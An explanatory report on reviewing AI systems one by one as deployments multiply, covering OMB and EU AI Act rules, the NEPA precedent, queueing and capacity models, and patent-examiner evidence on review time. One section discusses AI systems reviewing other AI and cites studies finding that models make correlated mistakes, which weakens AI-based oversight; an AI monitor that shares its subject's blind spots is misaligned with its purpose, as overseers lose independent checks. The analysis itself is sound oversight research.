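# Per-system review of AI as the number of deployed systems grows

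## Reviewing AI systems one by one, by class or by programme

Per-system review assesses each AI system, or each use of one, separately before anyone may deploy it. US federal agencies must carry out such reviews for AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. The European Union has legislated a similar duty for systems it classifies as high-risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices largely product by product.

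A review takes hours of skilled work, and organisations can add AI systems much faster than they can hire people to review them. Federal agencies listed roughly 2,133 uses of AI in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, and AI medical devices have multiplied too. The review load is the number of systems awaiting review in a period multiplied by the hours each needs, and the review capacity is the number of reviewer hours available in that period. When load exceeds capacity, either the queue lengthens or the reviews change, and a change in the reviews is much harder to see from outside.

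### A benefits tool goes through review

Suppose a federal agency wants a tool that ranks disability claims so that caseworkers start with the claims most likely to be approved. The rules for such a tool are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the President's policies on how the government runs internally. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the memorandum back to a "social impact statement" for algorithms that researchers drafted in 2016, then to calls for algorithmic impact assessments, and then to a first memo under President Biden in 2024. President Trump's OMB replaced that memo with the 2025 one but kept much of its structure, including the rule that an agency must stop using AI that does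 not meet the minimum practices.

The agency first enters the tool in its inventory, which it must update at least once a year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the entry gives the problem the tool is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data behind it.

A system's risk tier reflects its possible harm and sets how much review it gets. OMB in effect has two tiers, high-impact and not high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people, and OMB presumes that AI which serves as such a basis in deciding benefit claims is high-impact. A use can still be high-impact when a caseworker makes the final decision. A manager could argue that a tool which only sets the order of the queue is not the basis of any decision, since every claimant eventually gets an answer from a person,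 though a claimant at the bottom of the queue might disagree. An official who takes the manager's view must submit it in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

If the tool stays high-impact, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor keeps the model secret, testers can query it and observe its outputs, or send the vendor evaluation data and get results back. The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the fitness of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from inside the agency but outside the development team reads the assessment and notes any gaps. Those comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

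After launch the agency must keep testing, train its caseworkers, and give claimants a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The same officer may also waive individual requirements in writing, but must recertify each waiver every year.

These practices don't set how many hours the independent reviewer must spend, so two weeks of close examination and an afternoon's skim can produce the same signed form.

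### What counts as one system

OMB's unit is the "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. One piece of software that ranks claims and also drafts letters to claimants is therefore two use cases. Other units are possible, and the choice matters enormously. Take a single language model, fifty products that companies build on it, 400 uses of those products across government, and 5,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) at work within those uses. Give each review 40 hours and each reviewer 2,000 hours a year:

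| Unit of review | Count | Hours | Full-time reviewers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 40 | less than 1 |
| Product | 50 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Use | 400 | 16,000 | 8 |
| Agent | 5,000 | 200,000 | 100 |

Forty hours is far too little time to review the model and far too much to review one agent, so the last column is not a realistic staffing plan. But the technology is the same in every row, and only the rule for counting systems differs.

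Reviewing AI systems in groups saves labour but misses the context in which each system is used. If the benefits tool ranks rural claimants too low because this agency's rural records are incomplete, examining the underlying model will not reveal the problem. Reviewing each system separately can duplicate work when the fault is in the model itself. If the model misreads medical abbreviations, for example, fifty reviewers may each search for the same defect.

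OMB no longer tries to count every AI use separately. In its reporting guidance, it calls individual entries for every instance of off-the-shelf AI "impracticable" and lists twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings, sorting email and generating code, that an agency may report once however many offices have them. High-impact uses still need their own entries. OMB also exempts no model for being too simple, so the count includes plain logistic regression, as Friedler and Selbst point out. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses this decades-old statistical method to score patients' health risks. The official count can therefore rise because agencies have new tools or because OMB has changed its instructions about what to list.

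Agents make the unit of review even harder to define. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a general-purpose assistant that a company licenses for all its staff. Some people in human resources start using it to compare job candidates. Later the provider adds planning and the ability to operate other software. The assistant may then begin contributing to high-risk purposes that nobody deployed it for, so a reviewer has no single intended purpose to assess.

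### When a change restarts the review

A system can change after it passes review. OMB asks agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning an update to the tool or its context that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

The consequence is heavier under the EU AI Act, which treats a substantially modified high-risk system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028, so for now the test has to be worked out using hypothetical cases.

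CERRE works through an example that closely resembles the benefits tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer uses it on existing staff to decide promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the change is very likely substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify: extending the ranking to all advertised jobs, retraining on the past twelve months of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, or receiving an upgrade in which the vendor replaces the underlying model. Any of these might change who gets an interview. Since changes foreseen in the first assessment do not count as substantial, providers have a reason to draw that assessment broadly. This saves repeat reviews, but the first review then has to cover versions that have not been built yet.

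Restarted reviews add to the load. With *N* systems, *h* hours for a first review, *c* qualifying changes per system each year and *k* hours for each repeat review, a year's load is *N* × (*h* + *c* × *k*) hours. For the 400 uses above, four changes a year at ten hours each would double the load from 16,000 hours to 32,000, even with no new systems. Ten hours is a fair guess for a repeat review, compared with forty for a first, because under the European Commission's general guide to product rules a provider can skip repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

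The test for substantial modification misses some changes that can affect performance. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital runs four separately assessed systems in a chain. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and a routine recalibration improves its accuracy. The recalibration follows a plan declared in advance and does not count as a substantial modification. However, the system that monitors patients after surgery uses those scores as an input, so it may now be working outside the range for which its makers validated it, and the ward alarm may be worse as a result.

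### The environmental precedent

The most studied precedent for review on this scale is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* treats it as one of at least four models lawmakers can draw on for AI, and labels it "risk regulation as democratic oversight".

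NEPA has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has found normally to have no significant effect. A project in the class needs no further study unless something unusual about the site calls for it. An environmental assessment (EA) is a short document, at most 75 pages before appendices, for actions whose effects are probably not significant or whose significance is unknown. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the top level. An EIS is for actions with significant foreseeable effects, and it requires the agency to compare alternatives and invite public comment. About 99% of reviews stop at one of the two lower levels, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), a report from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ).

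NEPA's record is useful here because the law applies action by action, across agencies that range from road builders to land managers, and has produced decades of individual decisions to examine. The law is also procedural. CRS's overview for Congress, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), quotes the Supreme Court's statement that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may finish its study and still pick the most damaging option, although Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) counts many instances in which the process did affect the decision. OMB's AI memo is similar, since an official may sign off on a risk that the independent reviewer disliked.

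Courts enforce NEPA. Opponents of a project can argue that the agency chose too low a level of review or skipped an effect, and a judge will ask whether the agency took a "hard look". In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies and to confine themselves to the project at hand. By contrast, OMB states that its AI memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant who suspects that the independent review was a formality could not sue on the memo alone. CEQ withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025 and has since replaced its guidance on categorical exclusions (CEQ 2026), so most of the evidence on NEPA describes a system that is no longer fully in place.

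### Where the comparison is weak

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, use the environmental impact statement (EIS) as a model for documenting AI and find that AI documentation already repeats its faults. Officials studied projects piecemeal and struggled to see cumulative effects, and statements meant to hold projects to account became justifications for them. The volume of public comments was also a problem, because agencies had to answer every one and a single project in 2020 drew about 59,000. For AI, Mehta and colleagues object most to forms completed on one day for a system that keeps responding to its users. They favour reports with a running log of changes. They argue from a few examples and don't measure whether such logs catch more faults, but their objection to one-time forms seems right.

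A highway mostly stays as its environmental impact statement described it, but an AI benefits tool may get a new model next quarter. A second copy of the tool also costs almost nothing, whereas a second dam costs about as much as the first, which limits how many dams come up for review. AI products share components more than dams do, so one bad model can put the same error into fifty approved products at once.

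AI systems are easier to review than dams in some respects. An agency can run an AI tool on ten thousand old claims before launch and switch it off the next morning if it works badly, whereas it can't build a trial dam to see how it affects the fish.

### Reviewing more than one system at a time

If systems resemble one another, reviewers can try to assess their shared features once. In class-based review, one assessment covers every system that meets a stated description, with at most a short check of each member. Categorical exclusions in environmental review work this way. OMB favors a similar approach when it urges agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

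Programmatic review assesses a whole plan, such as an agency's five-year programme to automate claims handling. Later reviews of single projects can be shorter because they rely on it. Environmental lawyers call this "tiering". Under the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, an agency may rely on a programmatic document for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances arise. After that, the agency must check that the analysis still holds.

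Upstream review assesses a shared model or component once, at its developer, for all the products built on it. It can address the misread abbreviations but not the incomplete rural records.

### Telling good review from bad

The quality of review has at least five aspects, which can move in different directions. Coverage is the share of systems needing review that receive it. Depth is the effort and evidence that go into each review. The detection rate is the share of serious faults that review finds. Delay is the time an applicant waits, and follow-up is whether monitoring took place after approval and whether anyone acted on it. An agency can double its coverage by halving the hours per review, but a chart of coverage alone would not show the loss of depth.

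Most datasets record how long reviews took, because dates are logged routinely. CEQ compiled start and finish dates for 1,903 environmental impact statements, with a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, but its dataset does not record whether the statements' predictions came true. No comprehensive government-wide figures exist for the other 99% of environmental reviews, even on time taken. The federal AI inventory measures coverage instead. OMB uses multiple-choice questions to ask whether each deployed high-impact use was tested and independently reviewed, but does not ask what the testers found. Few records include a detection rate, because calculating one requires finding the faults that reviewers missed.

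The available evidence only partly makes up for this. Capacity models show what follows from assumed numbers of systems, hours and staff, so they are only as good as those assumptions. Experiments can measure detection directly because the experimenter knows which cases contain a fault, though the cases may bear little resemblance to AI systems. Environmental records cover many years of reviews with real stakes. They provide strong evidence on delay and litigation, and records of class-based permits provide some evidence on whether projects belonged in the class that covered them. Studies of cumulative burden and cumulative harm examine totals that no single review covers. AI inventories can reveal gaps in coverage. Medical device recalls come closest to providing a detection rate in the field, because a recall sometimes exposes a fault that was present at clearance. Surveys and case reports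 are closest to the daily work of reviewing AI, but they usually rely on people describing their own performance.

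## What capacity models predict

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit on review load as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the hours each needs at the required depth and *C* the hours available. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where AI lets anyone submit more material, but the same arithmetic applies to AI systems awaiting approval.

An office of ten reviewers, each with 1,600 hours a year for reviewing, can complete 400 reviews a year if each takes 40 hours. If systems first arrive at a rate of 200 a year, the office begins with half its time to spare. If that rate then grows by 69% annually, about as much as the federal AI inventory grew between 2024 and 2025, systems will be arriving at a rate of about 965 a year three years later. Reviewing them would take about 38,600 hours a year, and the office would still have 16,000.

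The review team can respond in three ways. If it keeps spending 40 hours on each system, a queue forms, and by year three about 400 systems are waiting, a full year's work. If it divides its time evenly, each of the 965 systems gets under 17 hours. Or it can give 400 systems a year the full 40 hours and let the other 565 through unreviewed.

Whether shortening reviews is better than skipping some depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI-drafted work such as code or legal files. They assume that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent, towards a minimum that more review cannot reduce. If their curve applies here with a minimum of zero, each system has one serious fault, and a 40-hour review misses 5% of faults, then a 16.6-hour review misses 29%. The office would go from missing ten faults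 a year at the start to missing about 280 in year three if it spread its time evenly, or about 585 if it reviewed 400 systems for 40 hours each and skipped the rest.

That comparison favours thin reviews because, on the curve, reviewers find faults fastest in the first hours. But reviewers may spend the first twelve hours getting access to a system and reading its documentation. If they find no faults in that time, thin reviews miss about 590 faults, and the office might have done just as well by skipping some systems.

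Commercial pressure encourages organisations to skip reviews. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. The paper concludes that organisations will deploy unverified AI rather than wait. A legal duty to review makes it harder to skip reviews entirely, but unless it sets minimum hours, organisations can still make them much less thorough.

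### How soon growth overtakes hiring

Naito's Proposition 1 gives the date of overload. Let the review load start at *W*₀ hours a year and grow at a compound rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *W*₀(1 + *g*)ᵗ. Growth in the number of items and growth in the hours each needs both count towards *g*. Let capacity start at *C*₀ and grow in a straight line to *C*₀(1 + *at*), where *a* is the number of people hired each year as a share of the original staff. Write *s* for the initial slack, *C*₀/*W*₀, which is 2 in the example. Load reaches capacity when

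(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = [ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)] / ln(1 + *g*).

If the office starts with any slack, the curve on the left of the first equation begins below the straight line on the right. Because the curve compounds, it eventually overtakes the line, and because it bends upward, it crosses only once. The office therefore becomes overloaded in finite time, however many people it hires each year, as long as that number does not keep growing.

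With no hiring, the ten reviewers become overloaded after about 1.3 years (ln 2 / ln 1.69). Hiring five more every year delays this only to 3.1 years.

Naito derives three corollaries. Multiplying capacity by a factor *κ* at the start postpones overload by ln *κ* / ln(1 + *g*) years if there is no further hiring. Doubling the staff therefore postpones overload by about 1.3 years, as does halving the hours per review. If the growth rate falls from *g* to *g*′, the time left is multiplied by ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1 + *g*′). The table compares repeated doublings of the staff with repeated halvings of the growth rate.

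| Number of doublings or halvings | Reviewers, with growth at 69% | Years to overload | Growth rate, with ten reviewers | Years to overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.3 | 69% | 1.3 |
| One | 20 | 2.6 | 34.5% | 2.3 |
| Two | 40 | 4.0 | 17.3% | 4.4 |
| Three | 80 | 5.3 | 8.6% | 8.4 |

Halving the growth rate once delays overload slightly less than doubling the staff once. Larger reductions in growth delay it more than further doublings of staff, because each doubling adds the same 1.3 years and requires twice as many hires as the last, while zero growth prevents overload altogether.

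The remaining corollary assumes that capacity also compounds, at a rate *h*, so overload occurs only if *g* is greater than *h*. To keep half its time free at 69% growth, the office would need about 138 reviewers after five years.

Naito prefers to slow intake, for instance by limiting submissions per person, as arXiv now does with preprints. Submitters may respond by putting more into each submission, so that *V* stays flat while *L* rises. An AI vendor could likewise combine five functions in one product. Naito also proposes a cap on the total hours that reviewers spend. In Proposition 2, the cap protects the depth of each review but does not limit the length of the queue. If demand keeps compounding, the office can keep the queue bounded only by admitting a shrinking share of new systems. The ten reviewers could admit 41% in year three and under 15% in year five.

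No data yet support these predictions. Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and uses assumed growth rates in the simulations. The paper also limits its argument to institutions that cannot control how many submissions they receive. A medical device regulator is one, since any manufacturer may apply. The argument applies less well to an agency reviewing its own AI, because the agency can reduce the number of reviews by buying fewer tools.

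Compound growth can't continue indefinitely. Ten years at 69% would bring this office about 38,000 systems a year. If demand instead levelled off at 600 a year, fifteen reviewers would be enough for as long as it stayed there. The model is therefore more useful for planning the next two or three years than for predicting the next ten.

### Delay before overload

Waiting times rise well before load reaches capacity. The simplest queueing model treats the whole office as one server that handles one review at a time, with systems arriving at random and the length of reviews varying at random. The mean time a system spends in the office, including its own review, is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 400 reviews a year:

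| Load | Systems arriving per year | Mean time in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 1.8 days |
| 95% | 380 | 18 days |
| 99% | 396 | 91 days |

Random arrivals bunch together. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the unused hours for the next rush. The closer the office is to full load, the less spare time it has to clear each rush before another one starts.

Treating ten reviewers as one server understates delay when the office has little work. Each reviewer completes 40 reviews a year, so a review takes about nine days even if it starts immediately. Delay still rises steeply near full load when the reviewers are modeled separately.

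Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula in which the average wait before review starts is the product of three factors:

- a load factor, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is load as a share of capacity;
- a variability factor, which is half of one plus the variance of review times divided by their squared mean;
- the average time a review occupies the office.

At 95% load, the simple model gives a wait of 17 days before review starts. If every review took exactly 40 hours, the wait would be about nine days. If a few very hard cases raised the ratio of the variance of review times to their squared mean from 1 to 3, the wait would be about 35 days. An office that reviews both simple chatbots and complicated medical tools could therefore have long queues even if its average review is short.

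These figures apply to an office whose load stays constant for a long time. At 69% annual growth, load rises from 95% to 100% of capacity in about five weeks, too quickly for the average delay to reach 91 days before overload. An agency that watches only its queue will therefore get little warning. It would do better to watch the share of reviewer hours in use, which passes 80% about five months before overload.

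### When reviewers choose how long to spend

The simple queue assumes that reviewers work the same way however many systems are waiting, but operations researchers have also studied what happens when reviewers can speed up. In *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan describe services in which spending longer with a customer adds value but lengthens everyone else's wait. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) study when someone who diagnoses cases through repeated imperfect tests should stop testing. The best policy is to continue while the answer remains uncertain enough, but the range of uncertainty that justifies another test narrows as the queue grows. Under congestion, the best decision can even contradict the test results.

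Bartolucci and Vivo obtain a similar result for people who check AI output. A reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability that it contains an error. Checking is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the loss from making everyone else wait, *κ* now stands for the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and *K* is the loss from a missed error. With *κ* = 2 and *K* = 10, increasing *θ* from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. A draft with a 30% risk of error is still worth checking, but the optimal checking time falls from 54 minutes to 12.

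The threshold also rises when the drafts become riskier. Riskier drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer's time more valuable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked cases, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%.

Reviewers in these models cut corners because doing so best balances the harm from delay against the harm from missed faults. Whether this is best for the public depends on who bears each harm. In AI review, the vendor feels every week of delay and can complain, while a claimant harmed by a missed fault may never learn of the fault. An office that responds mainly to complaints will therefore overvalue speed.

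People also don't follow the optimal policy very well. In the laboratory tests in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped gathering information too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. The result was less accuracy and more delay than under the optimal policy. When the queue is long, real reviewers may therefore review each system in more depth than the models predict, which would make the queue even longer.

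FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, is a real case of overload in per-system review. According to FedRAMP (2025), nearly 90 services were waiting at the start of fiscal year 2025, the programme planned to authorise only 50 that year, and final authorisation was taking more than a year. The programme moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. It also changed the aim of the final review from eliminating all risk to giving agencies the information they needed to judge risk themselves. FedRAMP ended the year with 144 authorisations, no backlog, and final reviews that took under 30 days. FedScoop reports that it had authorised 49 providers the year before.

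Output recovered, nearly tripling on a smaller budget. But FedRAMP's account doesn't compare the faults found before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from efficiency and how much from a less demanding review.

### What reviewing a class saves

Class-based review attacks *L*, the hours per system. Suppose it takes *F* hours to assess a class and *c* hours to check that each member belongs, compared with *L* hours to review a system separately. A class of *n* systems costs *F* + *cn* hours, and separate reviews cost *Ln*. The class is cheaper when

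*n* > *F* / (*L* − *c*).

With *F* = 600, *c* = 4 and *L* = 40, the break-even point is 600/(40 − 4) ≈ 16.7, so the class saves work once it has 17 members. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) describes a similar trade-off in law. A detailed rule usually takes more work to write than a general standard such as "drive reasonably", but less to apply. Both rules and classes also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover.

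After about 2.6 years, the office in the example faces 800 systems a year. Reviewing each separately would take 32,000 hours. If the systems fall into 20 equal classes of 40, the class assessments take 12,000 hours and the checks 3,200, for a total of 15,200 hours, which the same ten reviewers can just about manage.

The saving depends on how well the systems fit their classes and how large the classes are. If one in five systems fails the short check and needs a full review, the total rises to 21,600 hours and the office is overloaded again. Reviewing ten systems as a class takes 640 hours, while reviewing them separately takes only 400, so an office should not create classes for rare products just to be consistent.

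How long the office can keep up depends largely on whether new systems fit existing classes. If the number of classes grows in proportion to the number of systems, each system takes 19 hours on average, and the office becomes overloaded after about 2.7 years instead of 1.3. If the 20 class assessments are already complete and every later system fits one of those classes, each system takes four hours. The office could then handle 4,000 systems a year, enough for about the first 5.7 years at 69% growth. But the classes would have to be broad enough to include products nobody has built yet, and broad classes are the most likely to contain a system that doesn't belong.

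### One mistake, forty systems

Suppose again that each of the 800 systems has one serious fault and that review misses 5% of faults. Separate reviews miss 40 faults on average. Now suppose that all 40 members of a class share the same fault. The office makes 20 class assessments and misses the fault in one of them on average, which again leaves 40 faulty systems in use.

The averages are equal, but the outcomes vary far more when systems are reviewed by class. If separate reviewers make their mistakes independently, they will usually miss between about 28 and 52 faults. With 20 classes, there is a 36% chance that the office misses nothing, a 38% chance that it misses one class and exposes 40 systems, and a 26% chance that it exposes 80 or more, a number that would be almost impossible with independent separate reviews.

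An organisation that can absorb small failures but not a large simultaneous one should therefore demand a lower miss rate for a class than for a single system. Class review may achieve this, because a team with 600 hours can examine a shared model far more closely than a reviewer with 40. If the miss rate fell to 2%, the expected number of faulty systems would fall from 40 to 16. However, the extra time goes only to what the systems share, so a fault in one agency's local records would have to be found in a four-hour review instead of a 40-hour one. A shared fault is also easier to notice once 40 systems start failing in the same way, and a single correction can fix them all.

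Separate reviewers can also miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults independently, they both miss only 0.25% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. Reviewers who use the same checklist or test data will tend to make correlated errors, and so will AI reviewers built on the same model.

Two studies of language models suggest this danger is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.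 Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Good models may agree on a wrong answer because it is closer to right than the other wrong answers. Neither study tested models as reviewers of AI systems, and both predate the current generation of models. Still, they undermine the assumption that a second AI reviewer gives an independent opinion, particularly if the reviewer comes from the developer whose model is under review.

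### Do reviews get cheaper?

The ten-reviewer example assumes that every review takes 40 hours, but reviewers get faster with practice. If the hours per review fall by 15% (a guess) each time the number of systems doubles, each doubling multiplies the load by 1.7 instead of 2, and overload comes after 1.7 years instead of 1.3. Practice alone would stop the load from growing only if the hours per review halved with every doubling, which seems too much to expect from experience with forms and test procedures.

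Reusing earlier reviews can save more work. In fiscal year 2025, besides its new authorisations, FedRAMP recorded 350 cases in which an agency approved a service by reusing existing authorisation work. If every agency had started from scratch, the government would have needed several times as many reviews. Reuse works best when a product stays much the same from one customer to the next, so less of a review can be reused for an AI tool connected to each agency's own data.

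Hours per review could also rise, because an agent that operates other software is harder to test than a model that produces one score. Naito allows for growth in *L* but has no direct evidence of how large that growth is, and in the simulations the benefit of limiting submissions depends heavily on its size.

### Can capacity compound?

Evidence from academic peer review weakens the assumption that capacity grows linearly. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) examines the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference where other researchers review each paper. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while written reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859. Reviews grew by about 48% a year, slightly faster than submissions, and each paper has received about four reviews since 2021.

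Part of the growth in reviewers came from a rule that, from 2025, required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. Under such a rule, review capacity grows with the number of submissions. A regulator would have difficulty applying the same rule to AI, because vendors would have to approve one another's products.

The quality of the ICLR reviews is harder to judge. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though they were still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments also fell, from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, with most of the drop coming by 2023. These declines are mild evidence of strain, but they are far too small to indicate a collapse.

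AI reviewers could make capacity compound without new recruits. In Gan's model, software can do a share *m* of the checking at any volume, so the share of items checked is *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity / human load). If *m* is zero, the ten reviewers cover 41% of systems in year three. Coverage rises to 53% if *m* is one fifth, and to 100% if *m* is one, regardless of the number of systems. About half of ICLR submissions rested on benchmark results that someone could in principle check by rerunning the code, but the conference didn't do this, so its *m* stayed near zero.

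In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, if people still take part in each review, AI relieves the overload only if it reduces the total human time per case, including time spent repairing errors that slip through. In year three the ten reviewers can spend an average of 16.6 hours per system. If AI assistance brings a review down to 20 hours, the office remains overloaded even if it uses the AI every time. At 15 hours it can cope if it uses the AI for 94% of cases, but even at 100% it runs out of capacity again about ten weeks later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task by 15%, but occasional long repairs make waits longer unless the office was already more than about 76% loaded before it adopted AI.

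FedRAMP's pilot of automated validation ran into a similar limit. In 2025, the programme received 26 complete submissions in under three months but reviewed only 13 of them in that phase. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* attributes this to higher demand than expected, followed by a government shutdown that interrupted the work.

If AI did all but two hours of each review, ten people could cover 8,000 systems a year, enough for seven years of growth at 69%. Naito would still call this a logarithmic delay, but seven years is a long time in AI policy. Naito objects to letting AI check AI entirely, arguing that someone must verify the checker for as long as a person is accountable for the result. That is a good reason to keep some human work in the process, but it doesn't mean the work must grow with every new system, since a person could audit a fixed number of AI reviews each month.

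Dependence on automated review can also reduce human reviewing skill, an effect that review hours don't measure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents a model in which better automated checks can reduce the value of human skill while the checks are working. An organisation minimising its costs then builds no more skill than before, and possibly less, so it may detect fewer errors if the automated checker is later disrupted. Gan adds that if people learn to evaluate work by first doing it themselves, automating junior jobs will shrink the supply of experienced reviewers years later. Gan has not yet been able to test that prediction because the people whose training has changed are still at the start of their careers.

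## Experiments on reviewers with less time per case

Capacity models need an assumption about how many more faults reviewers miss when they have less time. To measure this, researchers need similar cases that received different amounts of review, but offices rarely assign hours at random. Promotions at the US Patent and Trademark Office come close, because a promoted examiner usually gets less time for each application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions.

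### Promotions that shorten patent reviews

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't set out grounds for refusal must grant the patent. Lack of time should therefore push examiners towards approval rather than towards random mistakes in both directions.

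The office sets the hours according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion to a higher grade cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%. The table gives the hours for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
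|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner's decisions at different grades, and also allow for changes that affected the whole office in a given year. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because people who stay for ten years may differ from people who leave, and those who joined in the 1990s were more generous from the start. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners don't receive better inventions to review.

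Examiners with more experience tend to have had more promotions, but some wait longer than others for the next grade, so the effects of promotion and experience can be separated. An examiner's grant rate jumps at a promotion and then falls gradually over the years in the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it is more than five percentage points lower than on arrival. If examiners simply became more lenient with experience, the rate would keep rising. Pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade, which don't change their time per case.

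Examiners searched less after promotion. The share of prior art that they found themselves, rather than took from the applicant, fell by five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by two points after allowing for experience. They also relied less on obviousness to reject applications. Showing that an invention isn't new takes one earlier document that covers it, but showing that it is obvious usually requires piecing several together and explaining why a skilled person would combine them. Rejections on quicker grounds did not fall. Lazy examiners could have cut back on any kind of rejection, so this pattern suggests that examiners were short of time.

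Courts test too few patents to show whether the extra grants were mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman studied about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the rules are similar and the offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to have won approval at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. Since granting more patents lowered the average, the extra ones must have been weaker than average, though some may still have been valid.

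The main doubt concerns supervision, because the last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign decisions on their own, and people may take less care when nobody checks their work. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which left the formal rules on supervision unchanged, but supervisors may still have checked less closely.

Over the period, the office granted 68% of applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the rate would have been 14 percentage points lower if every examiner had received as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, so the office would have refused 46% instead of 32%. If all the additional refusals would have been correct, the office wrongly granted about 30% of the applications it should have refused.

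### Two extra hours for everyone

Frakes and Wasserman studied the question again in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), using data on drug patents. They had the exact date of each examiner's promotion, so they could compare the patents the examiner granted in the year before it with those granted in the year after.

They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or a slow-release capsule. An examiner can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, and the law has clear rules on when a new compound is too close to an old one. It takes longer to judge whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious. If lack of time causes mistakes, it should cause more of them on secondary patents.

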